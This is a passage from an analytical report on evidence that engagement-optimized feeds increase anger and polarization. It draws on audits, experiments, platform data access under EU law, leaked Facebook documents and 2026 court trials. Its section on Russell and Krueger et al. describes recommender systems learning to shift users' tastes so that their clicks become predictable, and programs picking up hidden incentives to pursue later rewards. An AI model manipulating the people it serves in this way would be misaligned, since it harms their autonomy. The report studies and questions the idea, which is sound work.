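Milli and colleagues came closer to isolating the engagement objective by asking users about individual posts. Their browser extension collected the first ten posts in each participant's ranked timeline. At the same time, the team used Twitter's developer API to request the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all of the posts in random order. In February 2023, 806 participants completed the survey 1,730 times in total, each taking part in up to four waves.

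Authors expressed at least slight anger in 26% of the ranked posts and 18% of the chronological ones, and average anger on the survey's five-point scale was 0.47 SD higher in the ranked posts. Out-group animosity, meaning an author's hostility towards people on the other political side, was 0.24 SD higher and appeared in 11.6% of ranked posts and 8.5% of chronological ones. Readers also felt angrier after the ranked posts (by 0.27 SD), worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). These reactions were to single posts and may not last.

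Most of the political posts the ranker picked were welcome. Participants wanted to see posts like 56% of them and actively did not want 22%. For political posts in the chronological timeline, the figures were 60% and 16%. Showing the newest posts would therefore have satisfied people better, although experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. This is the best evidence that the ranker's choices were not just what users would have chosen on reflection.

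The extra anger need not come from the objective, because the two timelines also differed in these ways, according to the supplement by Milli and colleagues:

| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by authors the reader follows | 69% | 57% |
| Median age of a post | 92 minutes | 899 minutes |
| Average number of links in a post | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Appearances of Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 |
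| Appearances of the Reuters news agency | 532 | 14 |

Musk wrote roughly one in twelve of the ranked posts. The newsletter Platformer alleged during the study that Twitter had deployed code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues consider his amplification abnormally high. If the allegation is true, they were partly measuring the owner's preference.

The figures for Reuters suggest another explanation. News agencies post around the clock, so they fill a chronological feed. Any rule that limited frequent posters would remove most of their headlines. If headlines are calmer than other posts, the remaining feed would be angrier even if the system didn't predict engagement.

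### Comparing only followed accounts

Later audits excluded posts from accounts that users didn't follow. One of them, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), found that the ranker amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8% for 51 far-left participants (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). Ranking therefore seems to affect the political mix of a feed even when the accounts stay the same, though the sample was small.

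Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, also tried to connect amplification with engagement. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X answered questions about their values, based on a standard list of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and security. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. For each person, the team correlated the ranking of their own values with the ranking of values in those posts and with the ranking of values the algorithm amplified. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

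The accounts users followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm's amplification correlated slightly negatively with those values (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with theirs (−0.07). X's formula gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and keep seeing them.

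This explanation links a specific distortion to a specific term in the objective, so researchers could test it by changing the weight on replies. The evidence so far is slight. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or about 65 of the 961 actions the team could label. If X's owner had deliberately tilted the feed towards conservative posts, it would also fit Democrats' values worse than Republicans'. The team says its proposed mechanism still needs a causal test.

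### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues changed the ranking criterion, but only hypothetically. Each participant had rated roughly 18 different posts. The researchers scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then made a new timeline from each participant's ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

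This comparison comes closer than the others here to varying only the objective. The ranked and rebuilt timelines both draw on posts available to the same person at the same moment, after whatever moderation Twitter had applied. The rebuilt timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than the ranked one.

The decrease in animosity came almost entirely from showing fewer posts that attacked the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side stayed about as common, and the rebuilt timeline had fewer posts from the other side. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore be both more pleasant and more one-sided.

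Several differences remain, and the most important comes from the pool of posts. About half came from the ranked timeline and half from the chronological one, so a timeline drawn from both tends to include more fresh posts, more news headlines and fewer posts by Elon Musk than the ranked timeline, whatever criterion is used to select them. If Twitter boosted a post that the user didn't want, removing it would look like an effect of no longer ranking by engagement, even though engagement hadn't put it there.

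The criterion was also coarse. Participants wanted about 64% of the posts, so for a typical participant roughly 11 of the 18 tied for first place. The procedure mostly removed unwanted posts and then chose at random among the rest, so how it broke ties mattered a good deal. When the team broke ties in favour of posts without out-group animosity, hostile posts became much rarer and the feed did not become more one-sided.

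People may also say in a survey that they want less anger than they would choose in private. Nobody used the rebuilt timeline, so the comparison cannot show how users and authors would have responded to it over time.

### An artificial news site

Researchers who build their own platform can set the objective themselves. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, did this with a simple news site that listed ten articles about one event. Each article had a political position from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right), with two articles at each position, and each user had a position on the same scale. In the team's model, the chance that a user clicks an article is proportional to

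β^(10 − rank) × C

Here β measures how much a higher place in the list increases clicks, and C is the chance that a user with a given position would choose an article with the same position if rank had no effect. After clicking, a user may "highlight" the article by liking or sharing it.

Every click makes an article more popular, and more popular articles move up the list. The increase in popularity depends on two settings. The reward for active engagement, η, determines how much more a highlighted click counts than a plain one. Personalization, λ, determines how far the site separates the rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users:

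| | Added to the ranking of the user's own group | Added to the other groups' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Click only | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Click and highlight | 1 + η | (1 − λ)(1 + η) |

With λ at 0, everyone sees the same list. With λ at 1, each group's list depends only on that group's clicks.

The team estimated the users' behaviour from 432 people who saw the articles in random order. β was 1.09, so people were about 2.2 times (1.09⁹) as likely to click the top article as the bottom one, other things being equal. People preferred articles that matched their own views. Those at the extremes highlighted about half of what they clicked, while moderates and centrists highlighted 30% to 40%.

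This last difference lets the objective favour extreme articles. With η at 0, every click counts as 1. With η at 100, a click by someone who highlights half the time adds 51 on average (1 + 0.5 × 100), and a click by someone who highlights 35% of the time adds 36. Extreme users then have about 40% more influence per click over the ranking. The articles they favour move up the list, where moderate users are more likely to click on them too.

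In the main experiment, 1,534 people used article lists that changed as others clicked. Half of the lists had λ and η at 0, and the other half had λ at 1 and η at 100. Under the high settings, left-leaning and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and less on centrist articles. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. For right-leaning users, extreme-right articles had an average rank of 3.2, compared with 7.7 in the shared list.

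The experiment cannot show how much of this the reward for engagement caused, because the team tested only two of the four combinations with people:

| | No reward (η = 0) | Large reward (η = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared list (λ = 0) | People and simulation | Simulation only |
| Separate lists (λ = 1) | Simulation only | People and simulation |

In the simulations, personalization alone separated left-wing and right-wing clicks more than the reward alone did, and it raised extreme clicks at least as much. If the simulations are right, much of the combined effect came from giving each political group its own list. The simulations matched the experiment well, but the team could compare them only in the two combinations it had tested.

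The comparison list also relied on engagement, since it ranked articles by clicks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about personalized ranking that rewards likes and shares as well as clicks than about engagement optimization in general.

The experiment also has statistical limits. The team ran three independent lists for each topic and setting, and people using the same list influence one another through it. The differences were significant on most topics when the team analysed clicks singly or in blocks of 10 to 50. But if each list counts as one observation, a one-sided permutation test of three lists against three cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however clear the difference, because there are only 20 ways to divide six lists into two groups of three.

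The "audience polarization" that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured is the distance between the average article clicked by right-leaning users and the average article clicked by left-leaning users. It can grow without anyone changing an opinion or disliking the other side more. Participants also had to click on exactly one article, and they only said whether they would have liked or shared it.

### Changing users to make them predictable

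Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which became well known in AI safety. He argued that an algorithm built to maximize clicks will learn to change people's preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. In his account, people with extreme views are more predictable, so the algorithm will tend to make its users more extreme. The harm would then come from a strategy that the software had learned and that nobody at the company had thought of.

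The mechanism depends on whether training gives the software credit for later clicks. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of varied, ordinary articles and 20% of articles about one conspiracy theory, but after seeing ten of the conspiracy articles becomes a devotee and clicks on 60% of them. Over 100 recommendations, the ordinary articles get 30 clicks and the conspiracy articles get 56 (10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.6). A ranker that maximizes the chance of the next click will always recommend the ordinary articles. Only a system that in some way optimizes total clicks would recommend the conspiracy articles while they still get fewer clicks.

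Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a system can learn to pursue later rewards even when its designers meant it to consider only the present. In one test, a simple program chose repeatedly between two actions. "Cooperating" reduced its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward at the next step by a full point. A program trained only on the immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary training gave that result.

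When the team added population-based training, the programs often cooperated. This common method trains many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that had cooperated earlier tended to have a higher score at replacement, so it was more likely to survive. Selection therefore favored cooperating for a later benefit, which no copy's own training had rewarded. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test in three of five runs, even without such selection.

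The team also simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic at the top always increased the user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return, so the simulated users were bound to change. They changed faster when the recommender was trained with population-based training. Among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way also changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Moving the programs between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

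In 2022 Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter audit, published another simulation with Russell and two co-authors, in which users' tastes shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted those tastes in ways the team considered undesirable, and penalizing large departures from a chosen benchmark reduced the problem. Both simulations assume that recommendations change tastes in ways that help the recommender meet its objective. Simulations cannot show whether this holds for real people, or whether the effect is strong enough for a ranker to learn.

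There appears to be no public evidence that any deployed ranker plans in this way. Twitter's published formula adds up predicted reactions to one post and has no term for how the post will change the user. However, Google engineers reported in 2019 that part of YouTube's recommender used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that can credit a recommendation with what the user does later. That makes Russell's mechanism possible there, but does not show that the system learned to change anyone's tastes.

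Platforms' A/B tests could have an effect similar to that of population-based training. If a company keeps the version of a ranker whose users return most often after several weeks, it may unintentionally select one that has made those users more dependent or narrowed their interests. The effect would have to appear during the test, and a version that showed people better posts would also win.

Some newer evidence does not support Russell's premise that extreme users are easier to predict. When D'Ignazi and colleagues showed people articles in random order, centrists chose centrist articles about 40% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. People at the extremes chose articles matching their own position about 30% of the time, so centrists were more predictable on this measure. The menus contained only ten labelled articles on controversial subjects, so this is far from a general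 refutation, but an algorithm that sought predictable users would not necessarily make them extreme. Twitter's comparison does not support the premise either, since it found that personalization generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country.

A better test would use a group like Twitter's control users, who had never had a personalized timeline. If ranking makes people more predictable, after several years users with ranked timelines should have narrower interests than the control group, and a model given the same amount of data about each person should predict their clicks more accurately. Even a positive result would not show that the ranker had learned to cause the change, because people's interests could also narrow as a side effect of seeing more of what they already liked. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the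 ranker passed over posts likely to get immediate clicks in favor of posts that would make users more predictable.

### Whether an objective can cause a harm and whether it did

A simulation or an artificial platform can show that an objective is capable of causing a harm, which lets designers avoid that objective before anyone is hurt. But the claim that engagement optimization made Twitter's users more hostile is about one system in one period. Supporting it requires evidence that Twitter's ranker optimized for engagement, that a different objective would have produced less hostility with everything else unchanged, and that the difference was large enough to matter.

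In the Twitter audit, out-group animosity appeared in 11.6% of ranked posts and 8.5% of chronological ones. If the whole difference is due to ranking, it accounts for about 27% of the hostile posts in the ranked timeline (3.1 / 11.6), and the other 73% match the chronological timeline's rate. The engagement objective's share could be smaller, since part of the difference could come from the ranked timeline having more posts from strangers and from Elon Musk. It could also be larger, if authors had learned from years of ranking to write hostile posts that then appeared in both timelines. This is a rough estimate of exposure, and it doesn't measure how much of anyone's hostility came from the feed.

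A company could measure the objective's own effect by changing one weight for a random group of users and leaving the candidates, filters and boosts alone. X's new weights of August 2026 made replies count for less. If Epstein and colleagues are right about replies, Democrats' feeds should then have moved closer to those users' stated values. To attribute this shift to the new weights, an outsider would still need to know what else X changed that month and whether any users kept the old weights for comparison.

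## Obtaining platform data, code and internal documents

A platform's own records would settle many questions that audits and outside experiments leave open, such as which posts each user saw and what happened when the company changed a ranking weight. Outsiders have obtained parts of these records, but the company usually controls the sources, and most sources cover only part of the causal chain.

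| Evidence | Who controls it | Links it bears on | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company datasets and research tools | The company | Exposure, behaviour | Errors, selective publication, closure |
| Data donated by users | Volunteers, but the company can shut out the researchers | Exposure | Unrepresentative samples, legal threats |
| Access under EU law | Regulators and the company | Potentially everything from ranking to behaviour | Refusals and long delays |
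| Published ranking code | The company | Objective, ranking | Missing parts, no outside verification |
| Leaked documents | The leaker, then journalists | Objective, ranking, the company's own experiments | Selective, uneven in quality |
| Court documents | Lawyers and judges | Objective, and what executives knew | Chosen to win a case, cut short by settlements |

### Data from the company

Facebook's largest release of exposure data was its URLs dataset, which it began giving to approved academics in 2020. The dataset lists web links that users had shared at least 100 times and counts how often people viewed, clicked and shared each one, by country, age, sex and, for Americans, political leaning. Facebook added random noise to the counts to protect individuals. The noise barely changes the totals for a link that millions of people saw, but it can be larger than the true count for a small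 group.

In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published on its most-viewed content. Facebook then told researchers that it had left out about half of its US users, those with no clear political leaning, and apologized for what it called a technical error. Such an omission can badly distort a result. In a hypothetical case where political sites supplied 20% of the links that the included half saw and 4% of those that the omitted half saw, the dataset would put their share at 20%. The true share would be 12%, assuming both halves saw equally many links. Giglietto could find the mistake only because Facebook had published other figures to compare with the dataset.

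Facebook had also published those other figures selectively. The New York Times reported in August 2021 that the company had shelved an earlier edition of the same report, in which the most-viewed link was a news article about a doctor who died after a Covid vaccination. Facebook released that edition after the Times story appeared.

The URLs dataset still helped people check the company's claims. Bagchi and colleagues used it to question the 2020 chronological-feed experiment, and Meta neither funded nor reviewed their work. But they note that Facebook has not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody can use it to repeat the check on a later ranker. They also point out that platforms don't register their ranking changes, although academics preregister their experiments. A company that knew researchers were studying it could improve its algorithm until the study ended.

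Two other widely used tools have closed. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter ended free academic access to its API, the interface through which programs request data, in 2023, and how Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. CrowdTangle showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were drawing the most likes, comments and shares. A New York Times journalist used it to publish daily lists of the top links, which conservative commentators often dominated. Facebook correctly objected that the lists measured engagement and not how many people had seen a post, but only Facebook had the view counts.

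Milli and colleagues relied on Twitter's API for their audit, and the loss of free access makes such audits harder to repeat. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X charged at least $5,000 a month for comparable access by the time of the European Commission's case against the company.

### Data from users

Volunteers can share what they see on their screens, which is direct evidence of exposure. The best-known conflict over this method concerns the Ad Observatory, which Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran at New York University. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why each advertiser had targeted them. The researchers checked these copies against Facebook's public archive of political advertising and found political advertisements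 that the company had failed to label.

Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the team stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle. Facebook argued that the extension broke its ban on automated collection and gathered data about people who had not consented. It also cited the privacy programme that the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data through an academic's app. The Commission's acting head of consumer protection replied in a public letter that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

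The privacy objection has some force, because a volunteer's feed also contains posts by friends who have not agreed to share them. In this case, however, the people who had not consented were mainly advertisers, who had paid to have their messages seen. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and found that it did not collect friends' posts.

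The episode also matters for the browsing panels and reordering experiments described earlier, because they used extensions too. An uncooperative company can still stop such a study by closing accounts, threatening to sue, or changing its pages so that the extension no longer works. Donated data also have the usual weaknesses of volunteer samples and come mostly from desktop browsers.

### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

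Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections, fundamental rights and mental health (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and researchers can request data to study those risks. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services, as a search engine.

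Article 40(12), in force since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts and their likes. Researchers apply to the platform itself, which decides whether they qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and take only what their study of a systemic risk requires (European Commission, 2025).

Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, and a regulator decides instead of the platform. It became usable in October 2025, after the Commission had adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules, that July. An application goes through these steps:

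1. The researcher works out what to ask for. Under the delegated act, platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data and suggest how to provide access. The text on EUR-Lex makes clear that these suggestions do not bind the regulator.
2. The researcher applies to the regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, or to the regulator at home, which gives a non-binding opinion and forwards the application.
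3. The regulator of the platform's country vets the researcher, normally within 80 working days. Applicants must belong to a research organization and commit to publishing their results free of charge.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.
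5. The researcher gets access, which the Irish regulator can end if the researcher stops meeting the conditions, as Mondaq explains.

This second route could fill some of the largest gaps in the evidence. Public data show what people posted and how others reacted, but not who saw the posts. At a meeting in Paris in November 2026, Victor Alamercery of the Commission said that Article 40(4) opens up data such as individual users' exposure to particular content and the results of tests on algorithms, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Test results would let outsiders see what a platform learned when it changed one weight for only some users.

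So far, the promised data access is largely theoretical. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. None had led to access by then, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators had still approved none in mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial, which makes it hard to request specific data.

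Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team applied on the day the portal opened for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and was rejected in February 2026. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report that they failed five of seven requirements. Their proof of employment at two universities did not count because it was not in one of the regulator's official languages. The regulator also found that they had not justified the data and time periods they wanted, or shown enough independence, security and care over what they would publish. They take much of the blame and advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure, with lawyers and security staff involved from the start. One team's rejection is weak evidence of how strict the regulators will eventually be, but an application process that needs lawyers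 and security staff favours large institutions.

### Enforcement of researcher access

The public-data route has produced more conflict because the platforms act as gatekeepers. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The fine covered three breaches: obstructing researchers, a deceptive verification badge and a poor advertising archive. The Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. In October 2025, the Commission had also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, and companies can reply to them before the Commission makes any decision.

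Researchers can also seek platform data through the courts. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a group that studies elections, free access to public data until 30 June for research on the Hungarian election. The court accepted that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. The group lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue. German judges expect applicants for urgent orders to act within a month or two.

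In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to data, speed up its vetting, and lift its ban on their scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, is wary because the Commission has disclosed little about how the new vetting will work. A tracker that collects researchers' correspondence with platforms had recorded no applicant to whom X granted direct access. The EU's advisory board of national regulators found the plan as a whole insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The Commission then clarified several points and gave X six months to carry out the plan, to be followed by an independent audit.

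Platforms have defended their restrictions by arguing that the data are sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. But according to Bruns's notes, the same companies sell such data to paying customers. This refutes most of the argument about public posts, since X sold the access it refused to researchers. The argument still applies to non-public records, because a log of everything one person has seen can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, and a leak would harm people who never agreed to take part. Strict vetting is reasonable for such data, though it need not take so long.

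Even successful applicants will depend on the platform to extract the data correctly, as users of the URLs dataset did. Alamercery acknowledged that researchers will need to compare the data with other sources, including transparency reports and court documents. The law also covers only risks within the EU, so a study of how Facebook affected Americans in 2018 would have difficulty qualifying, even if Meta still had the data.

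### Published ranking code

Code is the most direct public evidence of how a platform turns an objective into a ranking. It can show the form of the scoring formula, the kinds of input it uses, and the rules applied outside it, such as the multiplier Twitter gave paying subscribers in 2023.

Published code is easy to over-interpret. The code Twitter released in March 2023 included labels marking whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, and many people took them as proof of favouritism. Twitter's engineers replied that the labels only sorted posts for internal statistics, and the company deleted them. The published code was consistent with that explanation, because the labels didn't feed into the score. But the labels did show that the company was tracking how changes affected Musk's posts, which gives some support to the suspicion that his reach mattered to its staff.

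Twitter said in 2023 that it had left out code that could compromise users' privacy or help people manipulate the system. It also withheld the trained models and their training data. The two invented posts in the first section show why the trained models matter. Post B, the provocative opinion, scored 0.425 against 0.185 for the photograph because the model gave it a 0.03 chance of a reply. If a model trained on other data put that chance at 0.005, with the same code and scoring weights, post B would score 0.0875 (0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.005), and the photograph would come first.

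Later releases have widened this gap. X published updated code in 2025 and then a new system on 20 January 2026. The new system relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok model of Musk's AI company. It drops nearly all the hand-written rules, according to AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. The new system may well rank posts better, but if the model has a preference for angry posts, outsiders can't read it in the learned parameters as they could read a hand-written rule.

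The January release kept a weighted sum of predicted actions but omitted the weight values. X published new values in August, as Li and Gao reported. Musk had promised to republish the code every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land (2026). Regular, dated releases would be more useful than a single large one because researchers could match changes in feeds with changes in the ranker.

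They would still not show which users had which version, because platforms test many changes at once on different groups of users. Just ten independent tests with two settings each allow 1,024 combinations, so "the algorithm" on a given day may be hundreds of slightly different rankers. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code. Comparing the code's rules with feeds that volunteers donate may expose a contradiction but cannot rule out an unpublished boost.

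Privacy is a good reason to withhold training data and perhaps a trained model, from which an attacker might recover personal details, but not the ranking weights, which are a short list of numbers containing no information about any user. The better argument for keeping the weights secret is that spammers would exploit them, though X has published weights more than once.

### The Facebook Papers

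Internal documents can contain the results of the company's own experiments on its ranker, which the other sources lack. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and US authorities a large collection of documents now known as the Facebook Papers. Much of it concerns a change in January 2018, when Facebook began to rank the feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the original formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how closely the two users were connected.

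In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off feed ranking for about 0.05% of users. Meaningful interactions fell by 20% and people hid 50% more posts, according to Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology, so the ranked feed served them better by these measures. Users without ranking also spent longer scrolling, whereas people given a chronological feed in Meta's 2020 experiment spent less time on the platform. People may at first scroll further to find something interesting and later give up, or the unranked feed in the 2018 test may not have been chronological.

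Other tests changed only part of the objective. The formula credited a post for the comments and reshares it was likely to collect as users passed it on. Staff removed that credit for posts about politics and health and found that less false material spread. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects. According to an internal note that the Journal quoted, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

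In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The Washington Post reported that the company's data scientists then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content in users' feeds, with no fall in activity. Most of the ranker stayed the same, so this is close to an experiment that would isolate the effect of an engagement objective. It is good evidence that the weight on "angry" reactions had increased people's exposure to bad content. The evidence is limited because Facebook raised the weights of the "love" and "sad" reactions at the same time, and outsiders have not been able to reanalyse the data.

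These tests measured only exposure and behaviour, and none of them shows that the 2018 formula made anyone more hostile. Another document describes the formula's effect on people who write posts, which experiments on individual users miss. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that European political parties blamed the new formula for pushing them towards attacks. One party's staff estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. This is the parties' own account, and they have an interest in blaming someone else for their tone, but it supports the idea that ranking changes what people write.

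Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change was not their source. This answers a claim that ranking is the only cause of division, but it doesn't address the internal tests of how much bad content the formula added.

Facebook had a stronger case when it objected to how people read individual documents. According to one widely covered slide, 32% of teenage girls with body-image problems said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook pointed out that this percentage did not apply to all teenage girls. If, hypothetically, a quarter of girls reported such problems, the share would be 8% of all girls. The girls were also judging the cause of their own feelings, which a survey cannot verify. A slide like this deserves much less weight than a randomized test, although the same leak included both and newspapers often gave them equal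 emphasis.

Leaks are selective at several stages. Haugen could copy only what she had access to, she chose what to copy, and reporters chose what to publish. A critic who finds ten worrying memos does not know how many reassuring ones were left out. This matters less for experiments than for opinions, because a sound test of one ranking weight is informative whatever else is in the archive. But if staff ran the test twenty times and someone leaked only the most striking result, that result would also be misleading.

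### Documents from the 2026 trials

Courts can compel a company to hand over documents, which reduces its control over what outsiders see. In the United States, thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their services to addict young people. The lawsuits concern depression, anxiety and eating disorders, so they are not evidence about political polarization, but the documents cover the same engagement objectives.

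K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian also known as Kaley, brought the first individual claim to reach a jury. She said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes a document in which Meta staff argued that the company had to attract children as "tweens" to win them as teenagers. Another document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

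Other exhibits concerned Meta's engagement goals. *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026) describes emails from 2014 and 2015 that set out Zuckerberg's aim of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. The Daily Journal reported that jurors also saw "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that Meta insiders had described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". Zuckerberg testified that the company had long ago stopped giving its teams goals for time spent, and he disputed the plaintiff's reading of the milestones.

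These exhibits show that Meta at one time tried to increase time spent and that some staff believed engagement still drove the ranking. The remark about the algorithm is an employee's judgement, perhaps an exaggerated one, and does not identify a ranking weight or an effect. The forecast that use will rise by 15% also does not show that the ranker would cause the increase, since a company might expect the same growth from better video or more friends joining.

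The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70%. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, according to Good Morning America (2026). The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed.

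### What a jury decides

The K.G.M. jury had to decide whether the platforms' design was a "substantial factor" in one woman's harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only or main cause. A civil plaintiff has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. Scientists usually ask instead how much an outcome would change, on average, if a group of people had a different feed.

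Researchers and a jury can reach different conclusions about an app without either being wrong. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 teenagers would become depressed without the app and that 220 do with it, because it harms some and protects none. The app then raises the rate of depression by 0.2 percentage points, which many studies are too small to detect. Only 20 of the 220 depressed teenagers, or about 9%, became depressed because of the app. A teenager who sues therefore needs evidence about her own case, such as when her symptoms began, how she used the app, and what else was happening in her life. Even if that evidence convinces a jury, the verdict is not an estimate of the app's effect on teenagers in general.

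Judges examine the general science before a trial, but only to decide what a jury may hear. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), the companies asked the court to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, meaning whether social media can cause such harm at all. Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed ten of the eleven proposed experts but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that she applied a California standard for admitting expert opinion. Under that standard, the judge must decide whether an expert reasoned from adequate material by an acceptable method, but doesn't have to agree with the conclusion.

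The rival explanations that trouble researchers also came up in court. Meta and Google pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home and noted that K.G.M.'s therapist had never listed social media as a factor. They also argued that science had not shown that social media causes mental illness. The jurors had to use their judgement to weigh these explanations, because nobody could observe K.G.M.'s life without Instagram. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in a later case Kuhl again let the defence present evidence of alternative causes, including sexual assault.

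The verdict also cannot support a claim that engagement-based ranking, as distinct from a design feature such as a beauty filter, was responsible, because the jury did not say how much of the harm each feature had caused. K.G.M.'s lawyers based their case on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A recommender, however, affects attitudes mainly through the content it selects.

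New Mexico's cases against Meta relied less on causation because they accused the company of misleading consumers, which a state can prove by comparing what the company said publicly with what it knew internally. Lee (2026) reports that jurors in the child-safety case watched a deposition in which Zuckerberg faced questions about internal research on young users' bad experiences. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that this case cost Meta $375 million in March and another $567 million in a second phase, which also brought orders to change its products. In October, a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after another jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal both verdicts.

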